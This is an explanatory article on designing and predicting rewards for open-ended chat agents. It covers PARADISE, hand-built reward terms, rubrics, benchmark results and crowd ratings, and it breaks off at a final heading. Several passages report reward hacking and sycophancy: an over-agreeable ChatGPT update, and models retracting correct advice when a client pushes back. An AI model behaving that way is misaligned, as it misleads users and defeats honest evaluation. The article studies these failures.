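# Predicting Reward in Open-Ended Conversation: How to Measure Whether a Chat Agent Succeeds

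## What a reward is, and why conversation does not supply one

Dialogue reward prediction uses a trained model to estimate how good a conversation was. Developers use the estimate to compare chat agents and to train them. *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents* (Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) lists task success, user satisfaction and human-likeness as possible measures of quality. It also says it is unclear which reward suits open-ended chat, which has no fixed task whose completion anyone could check.

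Such a number is needed for reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state (in a dialogue, the conversation so far), takes an action (a reply) and receives a reward, a number that indicates how good or bad the result was. *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* (Uc-Cetina, Navarro-Guerrero et al., 2022) defines the reward function as a mapping from states, or state-action pairs, to real numbers. Training changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each state, so that replies followed by low rewards become rarer. The agent cannot change the reward function itself. The aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards over the whole conversation, so a reply with a low immediate reward can still be the right one if it leads to better rewards later.

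### Scoring a restaurant search

For task-oriented systems, which help a user complete a checkable task, developers have a standard reward. Su, Gašić and Young (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, used it to train a spoken system that finds restaurants in Cambridge, England. The system covered about 150 venues. Callers could narrow the search by area, price range and type of food, and then ask for a phone number, address or postcode. The agent lost one point on every turn (a turn is one message from the user together with the agent's reply) and gained 20 points at the end if the dialogue succeeded. The return is therefore

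R = 20 × S − N

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and N is the number of turns. A dialogue that succeeds in 6 turns earns 20 − 6 = 14. One that fails after 30 turns earns 0 − 30 = −30. Both lengths are realistic: such dialogues typically take six or seven turns, and Su and colleagues capped theirs at 30, the point at which most of the failed dialogues with simulated callers ended.

The constant 20 makes a success worth 20 turns of the caller's time. A success on turn 20 scores 0. A success on turn 26 scores −6, which is worse than the −5 for a dialogue that fails after five turns, so a quick failure can score higher than a very slow success. That may fairly reflect a caller's patience, and it seldom matters because dialogues of this kind rarely run past 20 turns.

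S is harder to measure than the formula suggests. Su and colleagues gave paid callers a written task and then compared what the system had told them with what the task required. A real customer's goal isn't written down, and customers often answer inaccurately when asked whether they succeeded. Zhang, Takanobu and colleagues (2020), in *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog Systems*, judge that hand-set rewards such as completion rate and number of turns cannot reliably evaluate even a task-oriented system. But there is still a fact to estimate, because a caller who wanted the phone number of a cheap restaurant in the north of the city either got it or did not.

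### The same formula and a lonely user

Suppose a man tells a chat agent that his daughter has moved abroad and the flat is very quiet. They talk for 25 turns about the daughter, a soup recipe, and whether he should phone a former colleague. He hasn't asked for anything the agent could deliver, so there is no test that would set S. If the developer sets S to 0, the conversation earns −25, while ending it after one turn would have earned −1. If the developer sets S to 1 for every chat that ends without a complaint, the conversation earns −5 and a curt one-turn reply earns 19. Either way, S no longer separates good chats from bad ones, and the formula measures only length, with longer chats scoring lower.

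Length may well be a benefit in open-ended conversation. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018), a survey of the field, reports that developers of task-oriented systems try to minimise the number of turns per session, while developers of social chatbots try to maximise it as a measure of engagement. Its main example is XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that had attracted more than 660 million users since 2014. XiaoIce's developers gave it over 230 skills, most of them for answering questions or completing tasks, even though these shorten a session. They were optimising the expected number of turns over the long run, on the theory that people come back to a useful companion.

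Flipping the sign would reward the agent more the longer it kept the man typing. OpenAI rejected time spent as a measure of success in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), because "less time in the product" is often "a sign it worked". The company says it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, but that still measures engagement, over a longer period. A long talk might console the man or replace the phone call to his colleague, and the turn count would be the same in both cases.

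Some of what matters to him may not appear in the chat at all. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and people in that group also met more people in person. Two weeks after the period ended, the gap was 0.16. The effects are small, and 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so the trial is poor evidence about consoling conversations. But it does establish a kind of effect that no score given at the end of a chat could measure, since the effect came partly from people asking a friend or colleague instead of an AI assistant.

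*Living with AI Companions* (2026) comes closer to the man's case. It surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. This is a correlation, and nearly two thirds of the sample had dropped out by the second survey, though the study applied a statistical correction for the dropout.

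### Putting a prediction in place of a test

To supply the missing reward, developers train a reward predictor, a second model that estimates how good a reply or a conversation was. Language model researchers call it a reward model. It is trained on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the quality the developer cares about, such as a rater's score, a click on a thumbs-up button, or the number of turns.

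To test a predictor, researchers often compute the Pearson correlation between its scores and a set of scores they treat as true. This is the covariance of the two sets divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Correlation ignores scale, so a predictor whose scores are all twice the true ones still gets 1. Its meaning also depends on how the "true" scores were produced. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues obtained theirs by swapping random sentences into human conversations and counting the swaps. A high correlation with that count shows that a predictor can detect incoherence, but not that it can recognise a good conversation.

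An agent trained on a predictor may also find replies that raise the predicted reward but fail to improve, or even harm, the quality it stands for. Researchers call this reward hacking. A 2025 update to ChatGPT looks much like an example. OpenAI said the update made ChatGPT too agreeable, so that it sometimes told users what sounded nice instead of what would help. The company withdrew the update and changed how it uses feedback.

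### What makes a chat hard to score

A caller who asks for a cheap restaurant has already said what would count as success. Someone who types "I can't decide about this job" may want a list of pros and cons, permission to turn the job down, or just company, and may not know which. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* that the criteria for an open-ended task are often ambiguous and left implicit in what the user writes. They were training a model to build small web applications, where they could write down at least some of the missing criteria, such as that a panel must open when the user clicks. It is much harder to say in advance what a conversation about a job must achieve.

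Even a clear request can have many good answers. "Write a metaphor about time" has no single correct answer, and a program that compared each reply with a stored reference answer would mark down a better metaphor for being different. Such requests are common. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) started from 37,426 real messages to GPT-4 and identified 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 with a single valid answer, a ratio of about three to one. The ratio is rough because a language model sorted the messages, and the study covered only short English messages from single-turn conversations.

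People also disagree about which of the good answers is best. After a bad day, one user may welcome a joke that another finds insulting. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of replies, far more than the usual three or so judges per item, and the judges often disagreed. On some pairs, their votes were spread almost evenly over all the options. A predictor trained on the average vote may therefore learn preferences that no actual user has. Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate single replies, and found that existing reward models tracked the average human rating less well on replies that people disagreed about.

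The qualities that users value can conflict. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports that training five language models to answer more warmly raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks where mistakes are dangerous, such as giving medical advice. The warmer models were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the message expressed sadness. If the lonely man writes that his chest pains must be grief, he needs sympathy and a correction in the same reply, and the reward has to set how much each counts relative to the other, just as the constant 20 sets how much a turn counts. Developers who add up weighted partial scores have to choose those weights explicitly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conversational AI* (Jadeja, Varia and Shah, 2017) describes weighting such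 goals as the biggest challenge in the field, because most of them depend on the user's experience, which is hard to quantify.

The benefit of a reply may also appear only many turns later. On turn 4 the agent asks for the former colleague's name, which looks like filler if a judge reads that turn alone, but on turn 15 the answer lets the agent name the person it suggests phoning. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, criticised the dialogue models of the time for picking one utterance at a time and ignoring its influence on the rest of the conversation. A single score at the end would cover the whole conversation but would not show which of the 25 replies earned it. Jadeja and colleagues compare this to chess, where a player who gets no feedback on individual moves finds out only at the end whether they worked.

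Few users give feedback when offered the chance, so asking them is only a limited remedy for these problems. In 40,000 sessions with AI assistants, *UXBench* (2026) found 65 clicks on the dislike button, or 0.16%. Simple text-matching rules flagged 10,337 repeated questions in the same sessions, so dissatisfaction was far more common than reports of it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counted thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on about 0.6% of turns in a coding assistant. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) puts positive feedback at 1.25% of user messages and explains that people often end the conversation once they are satisfied. But a user who gives up in disgust can leave the same record. The few users who do give ratings are also an unrepresentative sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analysed rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, warns that these users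 select themselves and may mostly rate exchanges that went notably well or badly.

### Why the gap matters more now

In mathematics and programming, developers can get S without asking anyone. A program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and awards 1 or 0. Jin and colleagues credit such checks with enabling much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning and competitive programming. If training on these checks also produced good conversation, the lack of a reward for chat would hardly matter.

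*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does. The researchers trained the same small language model several times, each time with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts, and varied only the source of the prompts and the kind of reward. The table gives four of their results, in per cent. MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems, and HumanEval is a set of programming problems. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard consist of open-ended requests, and their scores are how often a judge prefers the model's reply to a fixed competitor's.

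| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths prompts, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On mathematics and code, the three trained versions are nearly level. On AlpacaEval 2, training on chat with a reward model scores twice as high as training on mathematics with a checker. The third row shows that using the reward model on mathematical prompts made little difference; the large gain came when it scored chat. An answer checker cannot score chat, because chat prompts have no reference answers. Training on more checkable questions did not help much either. Other researchers trained a model on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, all with reference answers,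 and it reached 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

A language model judged the responses for the last two columns, so some of chat training's advantage there could come from the reward model and the judge scoring similar responses highly. Length and formatting do not explain the advantage, since chat training still scored 77.0 on Arena-Hard with both discounted, compared with 62.8 for the answer checker.

So a developer can improve a model's mathematics by adding problems and computing power, while much of its conversational quality depends on how good the reward predictor is. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses. Conversations like the lonely man's are a small part of this use. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships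 and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. But more common requests, such as a cover letter or a plan for a week in Lisbon, have no reference answer either.

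## Scoring parts of a conversation as a stand-in for the whole

A developer who has no test for a good conversation can still score parts of it, such as whether the agent repeated itself, how often it misunderstood the user, and whether it answered the question. A formula then adds these scores into one reward. The reward depends on which parts are scored and how much each one counts. In the restaurant formula, the developer chose both by hand, scoring success and length and making one success count as much as 20 turns.

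### Letting users set the weights

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed getting the weights from users instead. It started by comparing two spoken agents that gave out Italian train times. One agent checked each detail with a separate question. The other built the check into its next question, so a caller who heard the wrong city had to object. The first agent completed more requests, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and nobody could say which difference mattered more.

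PARADISE needs a measure of success first. For each test dialogue, researchers write down the facts that the caller and the agent must exchange (here the two cities, the part of the day and the departure time) and check how many came through correctly. The measure, κ, corrects this for luck:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of facts conveyed correctly, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. If P(A) is 0.795 and P(E) is 0.079, then κ = (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.78. Correcting for chance allows comparisons between agents with different tasks, since guessing right among two options is easier than among twenty.

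The full formula subtracts costs from success:

Performance = α × N(κ) − (w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …)

Each c is a quantity the developer wants to reduce, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. N rescales each quantity by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This puts a count of 50 utterances on the same scale as κ, which never exceeds 1, so the size of a weight shows how much that part contributes.

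To find α and the w's, researchers ask users to rate their satisfaction after each dialogue, then use linear regression to choose the weights that best predict the ratings. Walker and colleagues illustrated this method with 16 invented callers, so their results don't describe real ones. The regression gave κ a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. Total length dropped out because it was closely correlated with repairs (0.91). On these weights, the agent that completed fewer requests scored higher (0.44 against −0.44) because its callers had far fewer misunderstandings to repair.

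Once fitted, the formula predicts satisfaction from measurements of the dialogue, without further ratings, which makes it an early reward predictor. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* applied it to real users of TOOT, another train-timetable agent. Speech recognition accuracy contributed most to satisfaction, followed by task success and elapsed time, and the best formula explained 55% of the variance in the ratings.

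### Doubts about the fitted weights

The ratings themselves are open to question. They come from a survey of eight items, from whether the voice was easy to understand to whether the person would use the system regularly, and researchers usually add up the answers. Kate Hone and Robert Graham object, as Hajdinjak and Mihelič report in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006), that neither theory nor careful experiment supports the choice of items, and that the total means nothing unless all eight measure the same thing. They probably don't, since an unclear voice and an unexpected answer are different faults.

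Hajdinjak and Mihelič also ran two experiments, with 76 and 68 users of a spoken weather service. In both, a hidden person did the speech understanding so that recognition errors would not mask other effects. In the first experiment that person also decided what the system should do next, and in the second a program did. Each time, the researchers fitted a formula to predict satisfaction, as measured by the same four survey items. In the first experiment, satisfaction fell mainly with the number of times the system had no data to offer. In the second, it depended on κ, on how often the system checked back or gave information, and on how often users abandoned a request. The two formulas shared no predictors, and their fit was moderate. They explained 39% and 34% of the variance, or 59% and 46% after the researchers removed about a tenth of the data as outliers.

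Hajdinjak and Mihelič think the formulas differ because the two ways of managing the dialogue really were different, not because the survey is unreliable. That would be a bigger problem for anyone who wants a reward, because if the right weights depend on the agent, a formula fitted before training may no longer suit the trained agent. Walker and colleagues had advised caution about applying a fitted formula to other agents or tasks.

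A more basic obstacle in open-ended chat is that κ requires a list of facts to exchange, and the lonely man and his chat agent have no such list. The 2021 review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* says that sophisticated chatbots are too complex for PARADISE to assess, and that researchers now use PARADISE much less.

### Three measures for chat

Li and colleagues, whose criticism of short-sighted dialogue models was mentioned earlier, built a reward from three parts that a computer can calculate from the text, without a task or a survey. They took the probabilities from a dialogue model trained on film and television subtitles, which they kept separate from the agent they were training. Below, a is the reply to score, q is the other speaker's last message, and p is the agent's own previous turn.

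The first part is ease of answering. Li and colleagues wrote down eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and measured how likely each one was to follow a:

r₁ = −(1/8) × the sum, over the eight dull replies s, of (1/Nₛ) × log P(s | a)

Nₛ is the length of the dull reply, and dividing by it keeps longer replies from counting for more. If the utterance a leaves the other speaker with little to say, dull replies become likely and r₁ falls.

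The second part, information flow, penalises an agent that repeats itself:

r₂ = −log cos(hₚ, hₐ)

Here hₚ and hₐ are lists of numbers the model uses to represent the agent's previous turn and its new reply. When the two turns mean nearly the same thing, the cosine is close to 1 and r₂ is close to 0. As their meanings diverge, r₂ grows.

The third part is semantic coherence:

r₃ = (1/Nₐ) × log P(a | p, q) + (1/N_q) × log P_back(q | a)

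The first term measures how well the reply fits the conversation. The second measures how well one could guess the user's message from the reply. "I don't know" scores well on the first term because it fits almost anywhere, but badly on the second because it gives no clue to what the user said.

The reward for a reply is 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃.

Suppose the agent has said "That sounds hard", and the man has answered that the flat is very quiet. Reply A is "That must be hard." Reply B is "What do you like to cook?" The inputs below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

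| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of a dull answer | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| r₁, ease of answering | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cosine with the agent's previous turn | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| r₂, information flow | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| Forward and backward log-probability | −1.5 and −2.0 | −2.6 and −3.4 |
| r₃, semantic coherence | −3.5 | −6.0 |
| Reward with weights 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | **−1.22** | −1.70 |
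| Reward with three equal weights | −0.46 | **−0.27** |

A wins with the published weights because it stays on the subject, but B wins with equal weights because it is fresh and easy to answer. If the first two parts share the remaining weight, the ranking flips when the weight on coherence drops below about 0.38. The formula doesn't show whether that weight should be above or below 0.38, and the man might well prefer either reply. Li and colleagues set their weights by hand rather than by regression on people's ratings. They also did not rescale the three parts as PARADISE does, so a weight of 0.25 does not give a part a quarter of the influence.

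The ranking can flip only because each reply scores higher than the other on at least one part. If B had scored higher on all three, no set of positive weights could have put A ahead. Weights matter when the qualities conflict, as they often do in conversation.

### What the judges preferred

Li and colleagues compared the trained agent with an earlier model that chose its replies only for coherence, which it measured in much the same way as r₃. Three paid judges looked at each item and could declare a tie.

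| Question put to the judges | Trained agent preferred | Earlier model preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which single reply is better? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which single reply is easier to answer? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Which five-turn conversation is better? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The judges saw almost no improvement in single replies but a large one in whole conversations, as one would hope from an agent trained to look ahead. However, they only read conversations between the agent and a copy of itself, and an agent that keeps its own copy talking will not necessarily suit a person. Simulated conversations also lasted longer, averaging 4.48 turns instead of 3.40, but this result is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues counted a conversation as over when an agent repeated itself or gave one of eight listed dull replies, and the reward had penalised both behaviours.

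The failures came from what the three parts left out. r₂ compares a turn only with the one just before it, so the agents could fall into longer loops, repeatedly asking each other's name and age. The agent also sometimes wandered off topic. It often ended its turn with a question, which raises r₁ whether or not the question is good (others have since tried to reward good questions directly). Li and colleagues concluded that a reward defined by hand "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects" of an ideal conversation, and that ideally, people would reward the agent.

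### Rubrics

Language models have since made it much easier to add parts. A rubric is a written list of criteria, and a judge, usually a language model, decides which of them a reply meets. A criterion can be anything a person can put into a sentence, including things a formula can't calculate. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics can be used in training to score the reasoning behind an answer that a program has already checked, or to supply a reward where no such check exists.

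Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried two ways of turning criteria into a reward. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not (c = 0), and a formula takes the weighted share:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

Each criterion's label sets its weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. One of the rubrics concerns a patient with dangerously acidic blood who needs sodium bicarbonate. It has two essential criteria (using the right formula, and recommending about 150 units over the first four hours), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. A reply might correctly calculate the full requirement of 780 units but recommend giving all of it. If the judge credits the formula, the worked steps and the use of the patient's data, that reply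 earns 2.4 / 5.3 = 0.45, despite recommending about five times the dose the rubric calls for. With a weighted sum, good marks on some criteria can offset a dangerous failure on another.

In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole list with its labels and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge can treat a dangerous dose as decisive. The developer no longer has to choose numerical weights, but also cannot see how the judge weighs each item.

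Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others. HealthBench is a set of clinical conversations for which physicians wrote the grading criteria. All the rubric rewards in this table are implicit.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, without a rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7 |
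| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |

Chat has no reference answers, so the relevant comparison is 23.9 against 32.0. The gain is substantial, but HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which may favour a model trained on them. In a separate science experiment, rubric training beat the plain rating by up to a relative 7% on multiple-choice questions, where practice with rubrics gives no such advantage.

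Rubrics that used the same general criteria for every prompt, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, because they missed what the particular question required. The weights hardly mattered. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The weights probably made little difference because a good medical answer tends to meet most of the criteria together, so few pairs of replies are like A and B above. There is less reason to expect this in conversation, and Gunjal and colleagues name dialogue among the areas where their method still needs testing.

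*UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric reward in dialogue, but to train a user simulator, a model that plays the customer. The reward is the plain average of scores for staying in character, reasoning well, acting on that reasoning, and resisting manipulation by the agent, so resisting manipulation counts as much as staying in character. The larger of the two trained simulators did best on the test that more closely resembled the rubric, a test of single turns whose categories include reasoning and strategy. It scored 76.6 there, while the best untrained model scored 60.2. Over whole sessions it had no advantage, scoring 73.5 against 73.6 for DeepSeek-R1, an untrained model.

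### Same task, different users

A rubric rewards only what it lists. Its writers can add something they overlooked, but a longer list can't capture what depends on who is asking. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) measures how much depends on the user.

The benchmark has 806 tasks in health, coding, mathematics tutoring, finance, customer service and travel. For each task, a language model plays several users in turn. Each user follows a private card that describes how the person likes to receive help, except for one neutral user who has no card. In every area but mathematics, all the users of a task start with the same question and first reply, so their conversations differ only after that. Deng and colleagues score the task and the user's needs separately. The task score comes from each area's own test or rubric. The needs score gives 1, 0.5 or 0 for each need on the card, but only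 if the user voiced it and the assistant had a chance to respond.

Among 20 current models, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on tasks with 80.5 and fifth on needs, while GPT-6 Astra ranked first on needs with 91.3 and third on tasks. Good models can therefore do well on both. The needs ranking may favor OpenAI's models, which took the first four places, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna played most of the users and did most of the judging.

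The task score and the needs score often disagree within a single conversation. In coding, 4,594 conversations with a card-holding user had a needs score and ended in a program that passed its tests. The assistant left at least one need partly or wholly unmet in 2,014 of them (43.8%). In one mathematics task, a student asked for a hint about setting up a sum, and GPT-6 Luna supplied the entire setup, leaving only the arithmetic. The student got the right answer and the task score was perfect, but the assistant scored zero on the request for a hint.

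A rubric can lack a criterion that matters to the user. In one finance conversation, a founder with 10 million dollars asked GPT-5.5 for an investment plan and got more than 1,600 words. The client said this was too much to act on, got 750 words, and complained again. The advice rubric had no item for length, and it gave the conversation 89.6%, the same score it gave when a neutral client left after the first reply. Adding a length item would help this client but hurt a client who wants every detail. The client's complaint contains the information the rubric lacks, and some developers train on such cues from users' messages instead.

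Scoring the user's needs is not enough, because users can push for worse answers. In another finance task, the rubric gave the most credit for naming a put option, a contract that protects an oil producer if prices fall. With a neutral client, 17 of 18 models named it. With a client who doubted the answer but offered no new facts, 16 of those 17 took it back, and the average advice score fell from 61.4% to 50.0%. All 18 conversations still passed on needs. The client's doubt had some basis, since other contracts also protect against falling prices, but a reward based only on the needs score would have favoured taking back the answer under pressure.

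Even the coding tests, which look like the most objective part of the benchmark, had a grading error. The grading program rejected a valid line of Python that agents tended to write when users asked for typed code. One such user appeared to lower Grok 4.6's pass rate from 93% to 63%. When Deng and colleagues fixed the grader and reran the affected programs, the pass rate with that user rose to 92%. They applied the fix only to this comparison, so the main results still contain the error.

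### A reward for deciding

The two scores conflict most in travel. Each traveller needs two things, such as a flight and a hotel, and has four private preferences about each. The assistant can search, reply, or record a choice, and it can't change a choice once recorded. The best option earns 1, another acceptable option earns 0.8, and a wrong option or no recorded choice earns 0. The reward is the average over the two things.

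Deng and colleagues compared this reward with the needs results across 19 models. Some needs on each card count as critical, and the reward had almost no correlation (−0.10) with how often a model met all of them. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the judge could reach a verdict on the critical needs in only 29.6% of the conversations. The reward's rank correlation with the score for all needs, critical or not, was −0.63, so models that earned more reward tended to meet the travellers' needs less well. No other area showed a significant negative relation.

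Most of that correlation came from a single need. One type of traveller, the "concise decider", wants a brief reason and a chance to respond before the assistant makes a final selection. Without this need, the correlation shrinks to −0.27, which with 19 models is compatible with no relation. The need does not affect the first correlation because it is not a critical one.

Meeting the need lowered the reward by delaying the choice. The reward averaged 50.2 out of 100 where the assistant met the need and 69.1 where it did not. Among conversations in which the assistant recorded both choices, though, the average was higher when it met the need (95.2) than when it did not (90.9). Assistants that waited chose no worse, but they more often reached the end of the conversation without recording a choice, and the formula scores a missing choice like a wrong one. Across all the models, the reward correlated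 almost perfectly with the share of choices recorded (0.99), largely because of how the formula works. Deng and colleagues concluded that the reward mainly measures whether the assistant commits to a choice, and they left it out of their comparison of task scores.

Three conversations show why this is a problem for a developer who must choose a single score. GPT-6 Luna found a traveller a suitable flight and hotel in Florence, left both open as the traveller asked, and scored 0 on reward and 1 on needs. Gemini 3.7 Flash recorded a rental car in Sydney for a traveller who had asked only to see one, and scored 1 on reward and 0 on needs. Averaging the two scores gives both conversations 0.5, and any other weighting trains the agent towards one of these two behaviours. On the same Sydney task, Kimi K3 named the flight and the car, asked whether to record them, and did so when the traveller agreed.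 It scored 1 on both measures, so no weighting could rank its conversation below the other two. The comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini, whose traveller also raised a towing requirement that no listing could confirm.

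## Training a reward predictor on judged conversations

The rewards described so far required someone to choose their components in advance. A developer can instead collect replies or whole conversations, attach a judgement to each, and train a model to predict the judgements. PARADISE did this using a few measurements per dialogue, while a neural network can use the words themselves. What the network learns depends on the judgements, which can come from people scoring each reply, a program labelling conversations automatically, or people picking the better of two replies.

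### Scores from crowd workers and live users

MILABOT was the University of Montreal's entry for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition for bots that chat about popular topics such as films and sport. People talked to it through Amazon's Echo speaker and could score the chat from 1 to 5 at the end. On most turns, 22 smaller programs proposed replies and the agent chose one. Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, built two reward predictors to guide that choice.

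To train the first predictor, paid crowd workers read the last few lines of real conversations and rated four possible replies to each from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (excellent), producing 199,678 ratings. A neural network learned to predict these ratings from 1,458 features, such as the average meaning of the words in the reply, the words it shared with the user's message, and which program had proposed it. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with ratings held back for testing. Crowd workers had rated about 8% of the network's chosen replies as excellent, more than double the share for replies chosen by simple rules. But they had rated about 46% as poor or very poor, partly because the programs often proposed nothing better.

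The ratings used to train the network were also biased, because crowd workers tended to overrate generic replies that suit almost any conversation. One such reply is harmless, but many are tiresome, and a person who rates a single turn doesn't see the repetition. Serban and colleagues corrected for this by hand, for example by changing every 5 to a 4 for four programs that mostly produced generic replies.

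MILABOT had to please live users rather than crowd workers, so the second predictor was trained on the scores that users gave at the end of 4,340 chats. This was too little data for 1,458 features, so the predictor was a linear regression on 23, including the first network's output, the length of the reply, the number of turns so far, and signs that the user was annoyed or confused. It had to predict the chat's final score from each turn. On new chats, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.19 with the users' scores and were only slightly better than guessing the average score every time, with a mean squared error of 0.96 against 0.99.

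Serban and colleagues blame the predictor's errors on the small amount of data and on unreliable scores. A good chat can get a low score because of a single misunderstanding at the end, and the score also depends on speech recognition and the user's mood and expectations. The data exclude users who left without giving a score, who were probably less satisfied.

The researchers then trained five versions of the agent and tested them, along with a hand-written rule, on live users. About 200 users scored each one.

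| How the agent learned to choose replies | Average user score |
|---|---|
| Pick the highest predicted crowd rating | 2.80 |
| Same network, adjusted to match the predictor of user scores | 2.74 |
| Reinforcement learning on recorded chats, with users' actual scores | 2.86 |
| Reinforcement learning on recorded chats, with predicted user scores | 2.84 |
| Reinforcement learning in simulated chats, with predicted crowd ratings | **3.15** |
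| No learning (hand-written rule) | 2.86 |

Neither version using predicted user scores did better than the rule. The best version used predicted crowd ratings, rescaled from −2 for very poor to +2 for excellent. Picking the reply with the highest predicted rating on every turn scored only 2.80, so the gain probably came from the simulation. After each reply, the simulator predicted what kind of message the user would send next, such as a question or a complaint, and continued from a recorded chat with a message of that kind. This let the agent learn how a reply affected later turns. It chose fewer generic replies and more facts and newspaper comments.

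The winner did not keep its lead in two further tests later that August, when Serban and colleagues compared it with the version trained on users' actual scores. The winner scored 2.92 against 3.06 in the first test and 3.06 against 3.03 in the second, and neither difference was statistically significant. Its earlier lead may have been partly luck. The researchers also suggest that the users had changed, with fewer children after the summer holidays and higher expectations among people who had tried rival bots. If so, even accurate labels can go out of date within weeks.

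### Labels without judges

Cuayáhuitl and colleagues wanted to avoid the expense of ratings. As mentioned earlier, they damaged human conversations by swapping in random sentences. One speaker's lines stayed as they were. For the other speaker, each original reply earned +1, and each reply taken at random from another conversation earned −1. If a program replaces three replies in an 8-turn dialogue, the five originals earn 5 and the three replacements earn −3, so the label is 2. The general formula is

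score = number of turns − 2 × number of replaced replies

which here gives 8 − 2 × 3 = 2.

The conversations came from Persona-Chat, a collection of small talk between people. The program copied each conversation once for every possible number of replacements, from none to all. This turned 17,877 dialogues into 149,308 labelled examples for training, and 999 others into 8,704 for testing. Making the examples took only computing time, and the same method would work on any collection of human dialogues.

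The predictor first represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for the meanings of words. It then processed the sentences in order with a gated recurrent unit, a network that keeps a running summary of the conversation. At each sentence, learned gates set how much of the old summary to replace. The predictor computed its score from the final summary. Because averaging discards word order, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same representation. The predictor can still detect an off-topic remark, such as one about driving a Honda in a conversation about horror films.

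Cuayáhuitl and colleagues trained separate networks to predict scores from 1, 3, 5, 10, 25 and 50 sentences of conversation history. The correlation between predicted and true scores was weak with 1 or 3 sentences, moderate with 5 and strong with 10 or more, and was highest with 25. They concluded that chat agents should use long histories.

The experiment may show only that a predictor needs the replaced replies in its input to count them. The program always replaced replies from the beginning of the dialogue, so a short window could miss them. For example, an 8-turn dialogue has 16 sentences, and the last five include the second speaker's replies from turns 6, 7 and 8. Those replies are unchanged as long as the program replaced no more than the first five, so the same input can have a true score of 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 or −2. A short window at the start of the dialogue would miss the later replacements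 instead. The average dialogue had about 15 sentences, so a window of 25 usually covered all of it, and a window of 50 added mostly empty space. The experiment doesn't establish how much history a person would need to judge a chat.

The labels also measure only coherence, since every original reply earns +1, even a dull or unkind one. If someone in the data had answered the lonely man with "well, that's life", that reply would have received a perfect score.

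### Do people agree with the automatic labels?

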